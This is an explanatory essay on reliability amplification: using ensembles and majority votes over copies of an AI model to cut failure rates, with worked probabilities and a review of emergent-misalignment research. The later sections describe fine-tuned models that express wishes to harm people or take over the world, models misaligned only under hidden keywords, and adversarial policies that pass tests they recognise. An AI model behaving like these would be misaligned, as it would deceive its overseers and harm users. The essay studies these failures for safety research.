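# Reliability amplification: reducing a model's failure rate with ensembles and deliberation among its copies

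## Why combining model calls multiplies errors

Reliability amplification is the attempt to combine many runs of an AI model that usually behaves well into a system that fails far less often than the model does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in October 2016 because he needed a solution for a plan to build strong AI systems from weak ones. In that plan, many runs of a model work together on one task, and each additional run adds another chance of failure.

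A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The policies discussed here are mostly trained models. The simplest example is a language model, which takes text as input and produces more text. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, but the output can still vary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Each run is a copy of the policy. Ten copies may share the same weights and differ only in the random draws.

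The failure rate is the probability of a bad output, and its meaning depends on what is random. A failure rate of 1% can mean that one sample in a hundred is bad, whatever the question, that the model fails every time on one question in a hundred, or that one training run in a hundred produces a model that nobody should use.

### Iterated amplification in one example

Christiano's plan, now known as iterated amplification, alternates two steps, one of which combines runs of a model to answer questions that a single run can't. In one of his examples, the base policy (the model whose runs are combined) is asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it returns "I don't know". A person with access to the model can still find the answer by asking smaller questions. The person asks one copy how to measure solubility and learns that it is the amount of a substance that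 dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Another copy gives 360 grams a litre for salt, and a third gives 2 kilograms a litre for sugar. The person divides the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

Christiano called this step capability amplification, which means using many runs of a weak policy to implement a slower and more capable one. In his illustrative example, one run of the weak policy takes a second and the combined system can take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs in sequence, and many more if some run in parallel.

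Distillation then restores the speed. The person and the copies answer many questions this way, and engineers train a new model to produce the same answers directly. If the training works, the new model compares salt with sugar in one call. Copies of the new model then help answer a harder set of questions, engineers train another model on those answers, and so on.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei, describes using the same loop to defend a computer network, a job too big for any person to judge whole. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A person can also judge the smallest pieces, such as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The loop uses both abilities to build a training signal for the whole job from signals for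 its pieces. But the experiments covered only five toy problems with exact solutions, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and used an algorithm in place of the human. The resulting models did about as well as models trained directly on the correct answers. These results are some evidence that the loop can learn, but hardly any evidence about how it performs when some of the pieces are bad.

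In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. One then repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Perfect training would end at a model that matches its own amplification. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody can build HCH because, as Hubinger points out, reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It still matters as the ideal that the training loop approaches, and so as the thing to examine when asking whether the loop leads to a good result.

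*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, compares the scheme's alternation of slow improvement and fast imitation to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero uses a slow search through possible moves to improve on its network's first guess, then trains the network to make the better guess immediately. The rules of Go determine who won, so a bad habit loses games and training can remove it. But iterated amplification is for tasks without such an external check. It trains the next model on the combined system's own answers, so errors in those answers pass directly to the next model.

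### The arithmetic of compounding

One wrong figure is enough to make the salt answer wrong. If the copy that handled sugar had returned 20 grams instead of 2 kilograms, the person would have concluded that salt was more soluble, even though the other two replies were correct.

Suppose that each call has a 1% chance of a bad output whatever the question, that calls fail independently of each other, and that any single bad output spoils the result. The result is then good only if every call is good. For n calls that each fail with probability p,

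P(bad result) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten calls fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. For a hundred calls, it is 63%. The ten-call example comes from Christiano, who rounded the result to 10%; the textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* retells it with the 9.6% figure.

| Failure rate of one call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
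|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Suppose a system makes n model calls, each failing with probability p, and any one failure makes the whole system fail. The system's failure rate is then roughly n times p, as long as that rate is small. For a thousand-call system to fail 1% of the time, each call must therefore fail only about once in 100,000 times.

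The independence assumption matters less than one might expect, because it already puts the combined failure rate close to the worst case. The rate would be 1% if the ten copies always failed together and exactly 10% if no two ever did. The assumption that one bad output spoils everything is easier to dispute, since a person who has made syrup would throw out the 20 grams. But Christiano treated the failing copy as an adversary, whose answer can come with a plausible argument aimed at whoever combines the answers. Assuming that any bad output ruins the result is a sensible precaution against that.

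Distillation passes these errors on to the next model. If each new model produces bad results as often as they appear in its training examples, three rounds of ten calls each raise the failure rate from 1% to 9.6%, then to 63%, then to over 99.99%. A lower starting rate only delays this. Starting from one in a billion, the failure rate reaches 63% after nine rounds. Real training might remove some rare errors or add new ones, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts.

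The growth also undermines the inductive argument for the scheme's safety. That argument starts with a benign policy, one that does not act against its users' intentions on any input, though it may be weak or mistaken. If amplification and distillation both keep the policy benign, every later model is benign too. Christiano conceded that the argument is weaker when each model is benign only with high probability, because the probability of an exception may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

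### Christiano's problem and its place in ALBA

Christiano responded by treating reliability as a separate problem. He asked whether one can use a policy that usually works to implement another that works much more reliably. As in capability amplification, the builder may run the base policy any number of times and use any other tool, within a time limit such as a day. The new policy must also have similar capability, because otherwise a system that does nothing would trivially solve the problem. He states the problem more exactly in terms of how close a distribution over policies is to a benign one.

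In his collected sequence of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano places reliability amplification among "possible approaches", between techniques for improving worst-case performance and a related problem, security amplification. Security amplification concerns a policy that behaves well on most inputs but badly on a few, so that an attacker who finds those few can make it fail every time.

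In 2016 the loop was called ALBA, Christiano's explicit recipe for training a series of ever stronger systems, each with an overseer that draws on the previous system. He thought ALBA needed reliability amplification whenever training used imitation, alone or with reinforcement learning (training by reward), because otherwise every round of capability amplification would lower reliability. He thought training by reward alone already gave some protection. An overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the reward by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system that maximises reward should still avoid actions that the overseer usually marks as terrible. But if reinforcement learning cannot be made arbitrarily precise, some chance of a bad decision remains, and amplification can multiply it.

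Christiano preferred to amplify capability and reliability in two separate steps because he considered it strictly harder to find a form of capability amplification that never loses reliability. The reliability step loses some capability, and the two steps together must produce a net gain in both. He had already added a crude version of reliability amplification to the ALBA code, just before the step that hands questions out to copies. In this version, three copies propose actions and vote. In his notes on the code, this moved one issue from the heading "will fail" to "needs improvement".

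### What "an ensemble of copies" can mean

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. The word now covers three arrangements that protect against different things.

Drawing repeated samples from one trained network is the way to build an ensemble that takes the fewest resources. *Iterated Amplification*, the textbook chapter, gives a medical example in which three instances of the same language model each analyse a patient's symptoms, and the final diagnosis is the one that at least two of them propose. The chapter describes the three as working independently. Their random draws are independent, but the instances share all their weights, so if the weights encode a false belief about a disease, all three instances have it.

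An engineer can also train several networks separately by the same recipe, which takes a full training run for each. Each network starts from different random weights and may be trained on the data in a different order, so faults that arise by chance during training can differ between networks. A fault in the recipe or the data can affect all of them. Models from different developers also differ in design, data and training methods, but they can still share errors because developers use much of the same public text.

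Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a model that works against its users, and nothing else ever goes wrong. A majority vote among three samples from one network still fails 1% of the time, because all three samples come from the same training run. A vote among three separately trained networks fails only when at least two of them are bad, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But if the fault is in the training data and every run picks it up, the separately trained networks fail together, and only a model trained on different data has a chance of voting differently.

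Christiano described drawing three agents from a distribution over policies. This description most naturally fits separately trained networks, although he also treated a distribution as one policy that acts at random. A reader of his post objected that combining three identical agents is useless. That is correct, and it also applies to repeated samples from one network when their shared weights cause the failure.

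### The model in fault-tolerant computing

Christiano's hope came from computer engineering, where redundancy solves the same problem of compounding errors. The simplest method is to compute a result three times and take the majority. If each computation goes wrong independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only when at least two computations are, which has a probability of about 3ε², or O(ε²) ("of order ε squared"). An error rate of 1% falls to 0.03% for three times the computation. If the hundred-call system above made each call three times and took the majority without error, its failure rate would drop from 63% to about 3%.

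Voting can work even when the vote itself sometimes fails. John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a network of unreliable parts can compute reliably even when the parts that correct errors are also unreliable. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal and performed each operation many times in parallel. A restoring stage, built from the same faulty gates, then brought bundles in which most wires agreed closer to unanimity. For a construction from NAND gates, a basic type of logic gate, he put the highest tolerable failure rate at 0.0107 per gate. Above that rate, adding more wires to the bundles cannot reduce the system's chance of failure below a fixed level.

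Christiano warned that the analogy between logic gates and reliability amplification is imperfect, and wrote that the problem as he had stated it would, if formalised, be impossible to solve without further assumptions. Working gates agree automatically because each input has one correct output, but three well-behaved copies of a model may cast three different votes, since two good plans for defending a network may have hardly a step in common. The copies have to negotiate an agreement, which takes time away from the problem itself. A bad copy can also argue, whereas a faulty gate only emits a wrong signal. If the bad copy is much more capable than the other two, it may well win the argument, which is why Christiano had to assume that the copies are roughly equal in ability.

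## What it means for a policy to be close to a benign one

Christiano defines the problem for a distribution A over policies. Training produces such a distribution, because repeating the same recipe yields a somewhat different policy. A is ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some distribution B made up only of benign policies. The task is to use samples from A to implement a new distribution, A⁺, that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε.

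Christiano called this version "still quite crude", and it gives no way to measure whether capabilities are similar. But its definition of closeness is exact, and it determines much of what an ensemble can achieve.

### Total variation and the mixture reading

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(A, B) = max over events E of |A(E) − B(E)|.

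An event here is any set of policies, such as all the policies that would leak a password when asked. The event that a policy is not benign has probability zero under B, so if A is within ε of B, it has probability at most ε under A. Conversely, if a fraction ε of A is not benign, discarding that fraction and scaling up the rest so the probabilities sum to 1 produces a benign distribution at distance exactly ε from A. The smallest ε that satisfies the definition is therefore the probability that a policy drawn from A is not benign.

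Christiano pictures the definition as a mixture in which the draw is a benign policy with probability 1−ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The definition doesn't require the policies in the ε portion to be adversarial, and they could misbehave only clumsily and rarely. But it doesn't limit what they do, so a method meant to work for every such A has to work even when they do the most damaging thing possible. That may include behaving perfectly until a mistake would do serious harm.

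Honest mistakes don't count towards ε. If a model gives wrong answers to 10% of chemistry questions, we can't infer anything about ε until we check whether any of the errors worked against the user.

Suppose a system independently draws n policies from A and combines them in some way. If we replace these with draws from B, one at a time, each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε, so replacing all n changes it by at most nε. If the system would never do harm when built from n benign policies, it does harm with probability at most nε when built from n draws from A.

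The bound is weak because it holds for every way of combining policies. With three draws, it only guarantees a failure rate below 3ε, which is worse than using one policy alone. To get below ε, a method must still work when one of its draws is bad. A majority vote, as used in fault-tolerant computing, does this if the benign policies agree, and it then cuts a failure rate of 1% to about 0.03%.

### Three populations with the same failure rate

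That improvement depends on where the randomness is. For example, a model might read a network's log files and mark each entry as harmless or suspicious. It fails when it marks an attacker's entry as harmless. Here are three populations of such models, all of which miss 1% of attacks on average.

- Bad policies: one model in a hundred misses every attack, and the other ninety-nine never miss any.
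- Bad inputs: every model misses the same 1% of attacks, every time.
- Bad samples: every model has a 1% chance of missing any given attack, with a fresh random draw on each run.

| Population | One run | Vote of three separately drawn models | Vote of three runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad policies | 1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Bad inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bad samples | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

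When the failures come from bad samples, a vote among three runs of one model is enough, because each run fails independently. When they come from bad policies, as with the badly trained networks described earlier, the three voters must be separately drawn policies. Neither kind of vote helps with bad inputs, because all three voters fail on the same 1% of attacks and are right on the other 99%. The vote is always unanimous, so the owner sees no disagreement that could serve as a warning.

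Only the population with bad policies fits the definition as written, with ε equal to 1%. If every model misses the same 1% of attacks, no model is benign on all inputs, and ε is 100%. Bad samples are an intermediate case. Christiano switches between a distribution over policies and a single policy that acts at random. This makes no difference for one decision, because a run with a 1% chance of failing is 1% away from a benign one. But it matters over a long sequence of decisions. A model with bad samples has a 0.004% chance of catching all of a thousand attacks, whereas 99% of the models in the population with bad policies catch them all.

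The populations also differ in how errors compound. Suppose that a system makes a hundred calls and any one failure spoils the result. With bad samples, it fails 63% of the time, as calculated earlier. With bad policies, it also fails 63% of the time if each call goes to a separately drawn model, but only 1% of the time if one model handles all the calls, since that model is either sound or bad on every call. A builder who trains one network and calls it a hundred times is therefore protected from compounding within a single round, but has no other networks to include in a vote. Training several networks makes a vote possible but raises the chance that at least one of them is bad.

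An average failure rate of 1% could come from bad inputs, bad samples or bad policies, and repeated testing helps distinguish them. If a tester runs one model on a thousand attacks and it misses about ten, the tester can run it again on those ten. The model will miss all ten again if the cause is bad inputs, and will probably catch all ten if the cause is bad samples. Bad policies are harder to find because 99 models in 100 would pass the whole test, so the tester has to train more models.

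### Why would failure be independent of the input?

Christiano republished his post in January 2019 as part of *Iterated Amplification*. One reader, who called their own comment rambling and confused, wrote that the scheme seems to need the chance of failure to be small on every input. If a model is very likely to fail on some question, combining copies makes failure more likely. For example, if a model fails on a question 90% of the time, a majority vote among three independent samples fails 97% of the time.

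The reader then saw that Christiano had assigned such questions to a separate problem, security amplification. That left reliability amplification to address the chance that a model stops being corrigible, meaning cooperative with the people it works for and open to their correction. On this reading, corrigibility is a property of the model's motivation and doesn't depend on the question. The reader also took a group's output to be incorrigible if any part of its reasoning came from an incorrigible copy, which explains why errors compound.

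The reader asked why motivation should fail in this all-or-nothing way, since they would have expected a particular input to set off the failure. One could reply that the process starts with a model that sees only tiny inputs and is corrigible on all of them, and that amplification preserves this. The reader pointed out that the failure probability should then be zero, which leaves nothing to amplify. They also asked whether reliability amplification would be needed at all if methods for improving worst-case behaviour worked perfectly.

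Christiano's only reply in the thread begins with "Yes" and restates that a benign policy must be benign for all inputs, and that a policy benign for only some inputs is a problem for security amplification. This settles what ε means but doesn't explain what would cause a failure that doesn't depend on the input.

He described one elsewhere, using himself as the example. Suppose that on one day in a million, by chance, he felt an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large group of his copies would be very unlikely to include more than one with that urge, so the group might want to destroy the world only one day in a billion. This is the population with bad samples, with days in place of runs. Trained networks don't have passing moods like this, but two sources of chance could have the same effect. Random choices during training can produce bad policies, and random draws during text generation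 can produce bad samples. The reader's question is fair for both. Chance in training might decide whether a model has a fault, but the fault may still appear only on certain inputs.

### Security amplification

In the same discussion, Christiano described failures caused by an input. A clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the group's work. Showing the argument to ten copies of him doesn't help, because all ten will then sabotage the work. He calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is the problem of using a policy to implement another one that is much harder to attack.

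Security here means how difficult it is to find a bad input, not how rare bad inputs are. If finding one takes an exponentially long search, nobody will come across one in practice. Each round of security amplification should multiply the difficulty, perhaps doubling an attacker's search time, rather than add a fixed amount such as an hour. The starting policy must already be fairly secure, because one that often fails on random inputs probably can't be made secure.

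He proposed meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. His example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a message contained the phrase, one copy would receive only a reference to a list of characters and decide to split the list into words. Other copies would each answer questions about a single word. Further copies would build a representation of the sentence's meaning, such as an assertion that something lacks a certain property, with separate copies representing the property and the activity. The system could then act on the message without any copy having read the three words together.

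Christiano later made the argument more mathematical. Imagine a well-meaning person who generates questions at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability of question Q. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so a question the person would almost never think of is very complex. Suppose that the simplest attack on one copy has complexity k, and that the group can break any question into pieces less complex than k. Every piece is then safe for the copy that handles it, and any attack on the group must be more complex than k. Building a group out of such groups raises the threshold again.

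The argument works only if the simplest pieces contain no attacks, and Christiano estimated how thoroughly people could check this. One person who tries a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can try about 200,000 a year, and ten people can try about 2 million. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

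Even if the method works, it makes the system less capable. A translator who is never allowed to see a whole French sentence will translate it worse, and after enough rounds the system may not know French and may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this, provided that the system could still learn to use outside experts safely.

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He gave no reason in the note. In March 2018 he had announced a prize competition for criticisms of the scheme, and one reader's entry describes a way it could fail. Because meta-execution can carry out any computation, an attacker could write an input that leads the copies to run the attacker's program as they take the input apart and follow it, even though each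 copy sees only harmless fragments. The reader credited William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, with pointing out that copies that see less are also less able to notice that something is wrong. Christiano listed a related worry, that copies that are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group.

So there is a definition for bad inputs and a hope of handling them, but no working method. How much this matters depends on how often trained models fail in that way.

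### What trained models look like

Some of the best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, though the training data contained no such statements. At first sight this supports the mixture reading, because the training seems to have changed the model's motivation as a whole, affecting its responses to all kinds of input.

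But the misaligned models fail less than half the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its training topic and sampled eight answers to each. They classed 26.8% of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's. All three are still bad policies by Christiano's definition, because none is benign on all inputs. A rate of 27% would result if every prompt drew about two bad answers out of eight, or if about a quarter of the prompts drew only bad answers. Voting among repeated samples would nearly always help in the first case and do nothing in the second.

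Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how far the result depends on chance in training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and, separately, on secure code for comparison. They used two random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Each resulting model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Given an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun.

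Two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither according to the paper's table, although the text counts six. The three models with split results scored worse after training on insecure code with both seeds, but for each, only one of the two gaps was statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B's gaps were 0.99 and 2.06 points. The 0.99 gap didn't count as misalignment, while a gap of 1.02 for Qwen3-235B did. The seed seems to have changed how misaligned a model became more than whether it did, so these three models are less clear-cut examples of bad luck in training producing a bad policy than the split results alone suggest.

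The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last point in training at which a model still showed no significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so stopping both runs at step 20 would probably have produced one acceptable model and one misaligned one. Both runs began from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds affected only a short fine-tuning stage, so two models trained separately from the start could differ more.

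The input also appears to matter a great deal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions, and that they could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity on the questions before fine-tuning. If the weak points are partly visible before the harmful training begins, separate fine-tuning runs from the same starting model probably share many of them, and a vote among those runs would fail where they overlap. Later experiments measure such shared errors directly.

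Models can also be bad on a narrow set of inputs and look sound everywhere else. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises 2026 experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts are present. They tried three common remedies: diluting the harmful data with other data, fine-tuning afterwards on harmless data, and adding a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. All three left the misalignment in place on prompts that resembled the harmful training data but hid it from general tests, which made the population with bad inputs harder to recognise.

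All of this comes from models that researchers trained on harmful or flawed examples, so it is evidence about the form failure takes, not about how often ordinary training produces it. The effect may also be less stable than the first reports suggested. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this depended on surface features of the data. When the researchers evened out those features and kept the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

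Still, none of these results shows a clean split between policies that are benign everywhere and policies that are adversarial everywhere. Chance in training affects how misaligned a model becomes, the input affects where the misalignment shows, and sampling affects whether a particular answer is bad. An ensemble can reduce the failures that come from training and sampling. I expect the failures that come from the input to remain, and Christiano's definition makes no allowance for them.

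### How hard ε is to measure

Suppose a tester runs N independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 300 clean tests, that bound is about 1%. The thousand-call system described earlier needed calls that fail only once in 100,000 times, and confirming that takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

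What counts as one test depends on the population. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 completions from each model, three for each of 240 openings. If failures came from sampling alone, 720 clean completions would bound the failure rate at about 0.4%. If failures came from the input, the three completions of an opening would all pass or all fail, and the 240 openings would bound the rate only at about 1.25%. For bad policies, one test is a whole training run. Schreiber and Goldstein had two clean runs for the models that never became misaligned, which is compatible with a recipe that produces a bad model up to 78% of the time. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/N shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.) Bounding ε at 1% would take 299 clean training runs, more than anyone does for a large model.

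The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Neither figure is the failure rate on questions real users would ask. For the models of Dubiński and colleagues, a test with millions of questions could find no failures if the questions lacked the right keywords.

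A person or a model also has to judge which answers are bad. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 completions, their agreement was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge that misses half of all bad answers doubles the bound, from 3/N to 6/N. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that published misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also note that the tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment, which matters here because a benign policy may be incompetent. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

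More tests can reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they can't rule out the adversary in the mixture reading, because an adversarial policy can pass any test it recognises. In that case, the 3/N bound describes only how the policy behaves when tested, and any claim that ε is small has to rest partly on other evidence, such as knowledge of how training shaped the policy or an inspection of its internals.

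## Voting among independent copies

The 3ε² given earlier for the failure rate of a vote among three is an approximation. To find the exact rate, take a question with two possible answers, let ε be the probability that one copy gets it wrong, and let three copies answer with independent random draws. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) because any of the three can be the one that is right. It also fails if all three are wrong, which has probability ε³. Adding the two gives

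P(wrong vote) = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If each copy is wrong independently with probability ε = 1%, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the vote fails only if at least three are wrong, which has probability 10ε³ − 15ε⁴ + 6ε⁵, or about 0.001%. Each further pair of votes divides the failure rate by about 30.

| Chance that one copy is wrong | 3 votes | 5 votes | 101 votes |
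|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | negligible |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | negligible |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |

Voting increases the error rate when a copy is wrong more often than right. If one copy answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, a vote among three copies is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 68% of the time. These figures assume that all the wrong copies give the same answer, as they must when there are only two options.

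The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this for juries in 1785. If each juror is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks towards zero as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) states Condorcet's jury theorem with numbers. For n votes that are each right with probability p above one half,

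P(wrong vote) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

When p is below one half, the same expression limits the chance that the vote is right. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to fall from its expected value. It shows that the failure rate drops exponentially as votes are added, but it is very loose for a reliable model. With p = 0.99 and five votes, the bound is 9.1%, while the true failure rate is 0.001%. The bound is closer to the true rate when p is near one half. With p = 0.6, 231 votes are needed to bring the bound below 1%, while about 130 are enough to bring the true rate below 1%.

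So far, ε has been the failure rate on one question, where only the random draws vary. A model's average accuracy over many questions doesn't determine whether voting will raise or lower its score. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on each of 40 questions and 40% of the time on each of 60 others. One run scores 60% on average. With enough votes, the model gets all of the 40 right and all of the 60 wrong, so its score falls to 40%. If it were right 55% of the time on each of the 60 harder questions, one run would score 69% on average and voting would raise that to 100%.

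### Plurality with many possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers. A plurality vote returns the answer with the most votes, even without a majority. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A single copy is then wrong 70% of the time, but the right answer still wins if there are enough votes, because it is more likely than any one wrong answer.

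The number of votes needed depends on the margin γ, the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one. In the example, γ is 0.2. To see why, compare the right answer with a single rival. Each vote adds 1 to the right answer's lead, subtracts 1, or leaves it unchanged if it goes to some other answer. The average change per vote is at least γ, so by Hoeffding's inequality the rival draws level or goes ahead after n votes with probability at most exp(−nγ²/2). With M possible answers there are M − 1 rivals, and adding up their chances gives

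P(wrong vote) ≤ (M − 1) exp(−nγ²/2).

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves this bound and notes that it covers repeated samples from one language model. In the example, the bound guarantees a failure rate below 1% after 328 votes. Because the bound depends on γ², halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows by the same argument that if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning tends to zero as votes are added.

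These results describe what happens with many votes, but *DéjàVu* (2026) proves one that holds for any number. If one answer is more likely than another in a single draw, a plurality vote with ties broken at random never lowers the first answer's odds relative to the second. So when the right answer is the most likely one, voting never makes it less likely.

When the right answer is the model's second most likely answer, a few votes may help while many votes hurt. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 35%, the right answer has 33%, and 32 other answers have 1% each. Three votes raise the right answer's chance of winning from 33% to 36%, because the 1% answers rarely get two votes. With enough votes, however, the 35% answer wins nearly every time. A builder who sees an improvement with three votes could therefore wrongly conclude that three thousand would work better still.

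Ties are more common when there are many possible answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found ties in 7.5% of runs on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Switching to a random tie-break hardly changed the paper's results.

### Self-consistency in language models

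The standard use of plurality voting with language models is called self-consistency. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for questions where a model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes the method as sampling many responses, extracting the final answer from each, and returning the most frequent one. The vote counts only the final answers, so responses that reach the same answer by different reasoning are counted together.

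*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an early result in which voting improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without extra training.

Later measurements show how much the gain varies with the task. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took five votes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. Voting raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 94.0% on GSM8K, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on professional medicine questions. If every medical question had the same 21% chance of a wrong answer, five votes would have brought accuracy to at least 93%. The model must therefore have repeated the same wrong answers on many of these questions. Voting raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%, and from 62.0% to 72.4% for Llama3.1-8B, another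 small model.

Voting can also lower a score, as in the example with 60 hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared 64 votes with a single sample and found that, for small models, voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems. It then tested whether a few samples could identify the problems worth voting on. Neither the share of samples that agreed nor the model's uncertainty over each fragment of text it produced was a useful signal.

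*DIANOIA* (2026) reports that self-consistency scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, while a single model scored 70.0%. If the test used the usual 30 problems, the gap is four problems. *DIANOIA* attributes the drop to problems that the model solves less than half the time, but this can't be the whole explanation. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so a correct answer that appears in 30% of samples can easily win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. Voting does harm only if the wrong samples also concentrate on one number.

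*Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) found both patterns in models that solve visual puzzles by generating rough pictures or videos of a solution. On one set of mazes, the wrong plans either differed from one another or were incomplete and not counted. Choosing the most common plan among ten sketches solved 84.0% of the mazes, almost as many as the 84.7% for which at least one sketch was right. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, failed sketches often repeated the same wrong plan, and voting stopped helping.

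### The sampling amplification theorem

In a long task, a vote has to be right at every step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how many samples this takes. They consider a chain of n steps in which each step starts from the result of the one before and nothing repairs an error once a vote has settled it. Their theorem on "sampling amplification" assumes that, at every correct state, the right next step is likelier than each wrong one by at least γ, and that at most A wrong ones have any chance of coming up. If the system takes a plurality vote among

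m ≥ (2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

independent samples at each step, the whole chain fails with probability at most δ.

The proof uses the plurality bound above. At one step, each wrong alternative gets at least as many votes as the right one with probability at most exp(−mγ²/2), so the step fails with probability at most A exp(−mγ²/2). The formula for m makes this at most δ/n, so the probability that any of the n steps fails is at most δ.

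The table gives the number of votes per step that the theorem requires when each step has ten possible wrong answers and the whole task is allowed to fail 1% of the time.

| Margin γ | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 110 | about 170 |
| 0.2 | about 690 | about 1,040 |
| 0.1 | about 2,800 | about 4,100 |
| 0.05 | about 11,000 | about 17,000 |

The number of votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. A task a thousand times longer needs about 50% more votes per step. The margin matters far more, since halving it quadruples the number of votes needed.

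For a reliable model, these numbers are much higher than necessary. With a single wrong alternative and a 1% failure rate per call, the theorem gives 24 votes per step over 1,000 steps. Five are enough, since a five-way vote fails only about once in 100,000 times.

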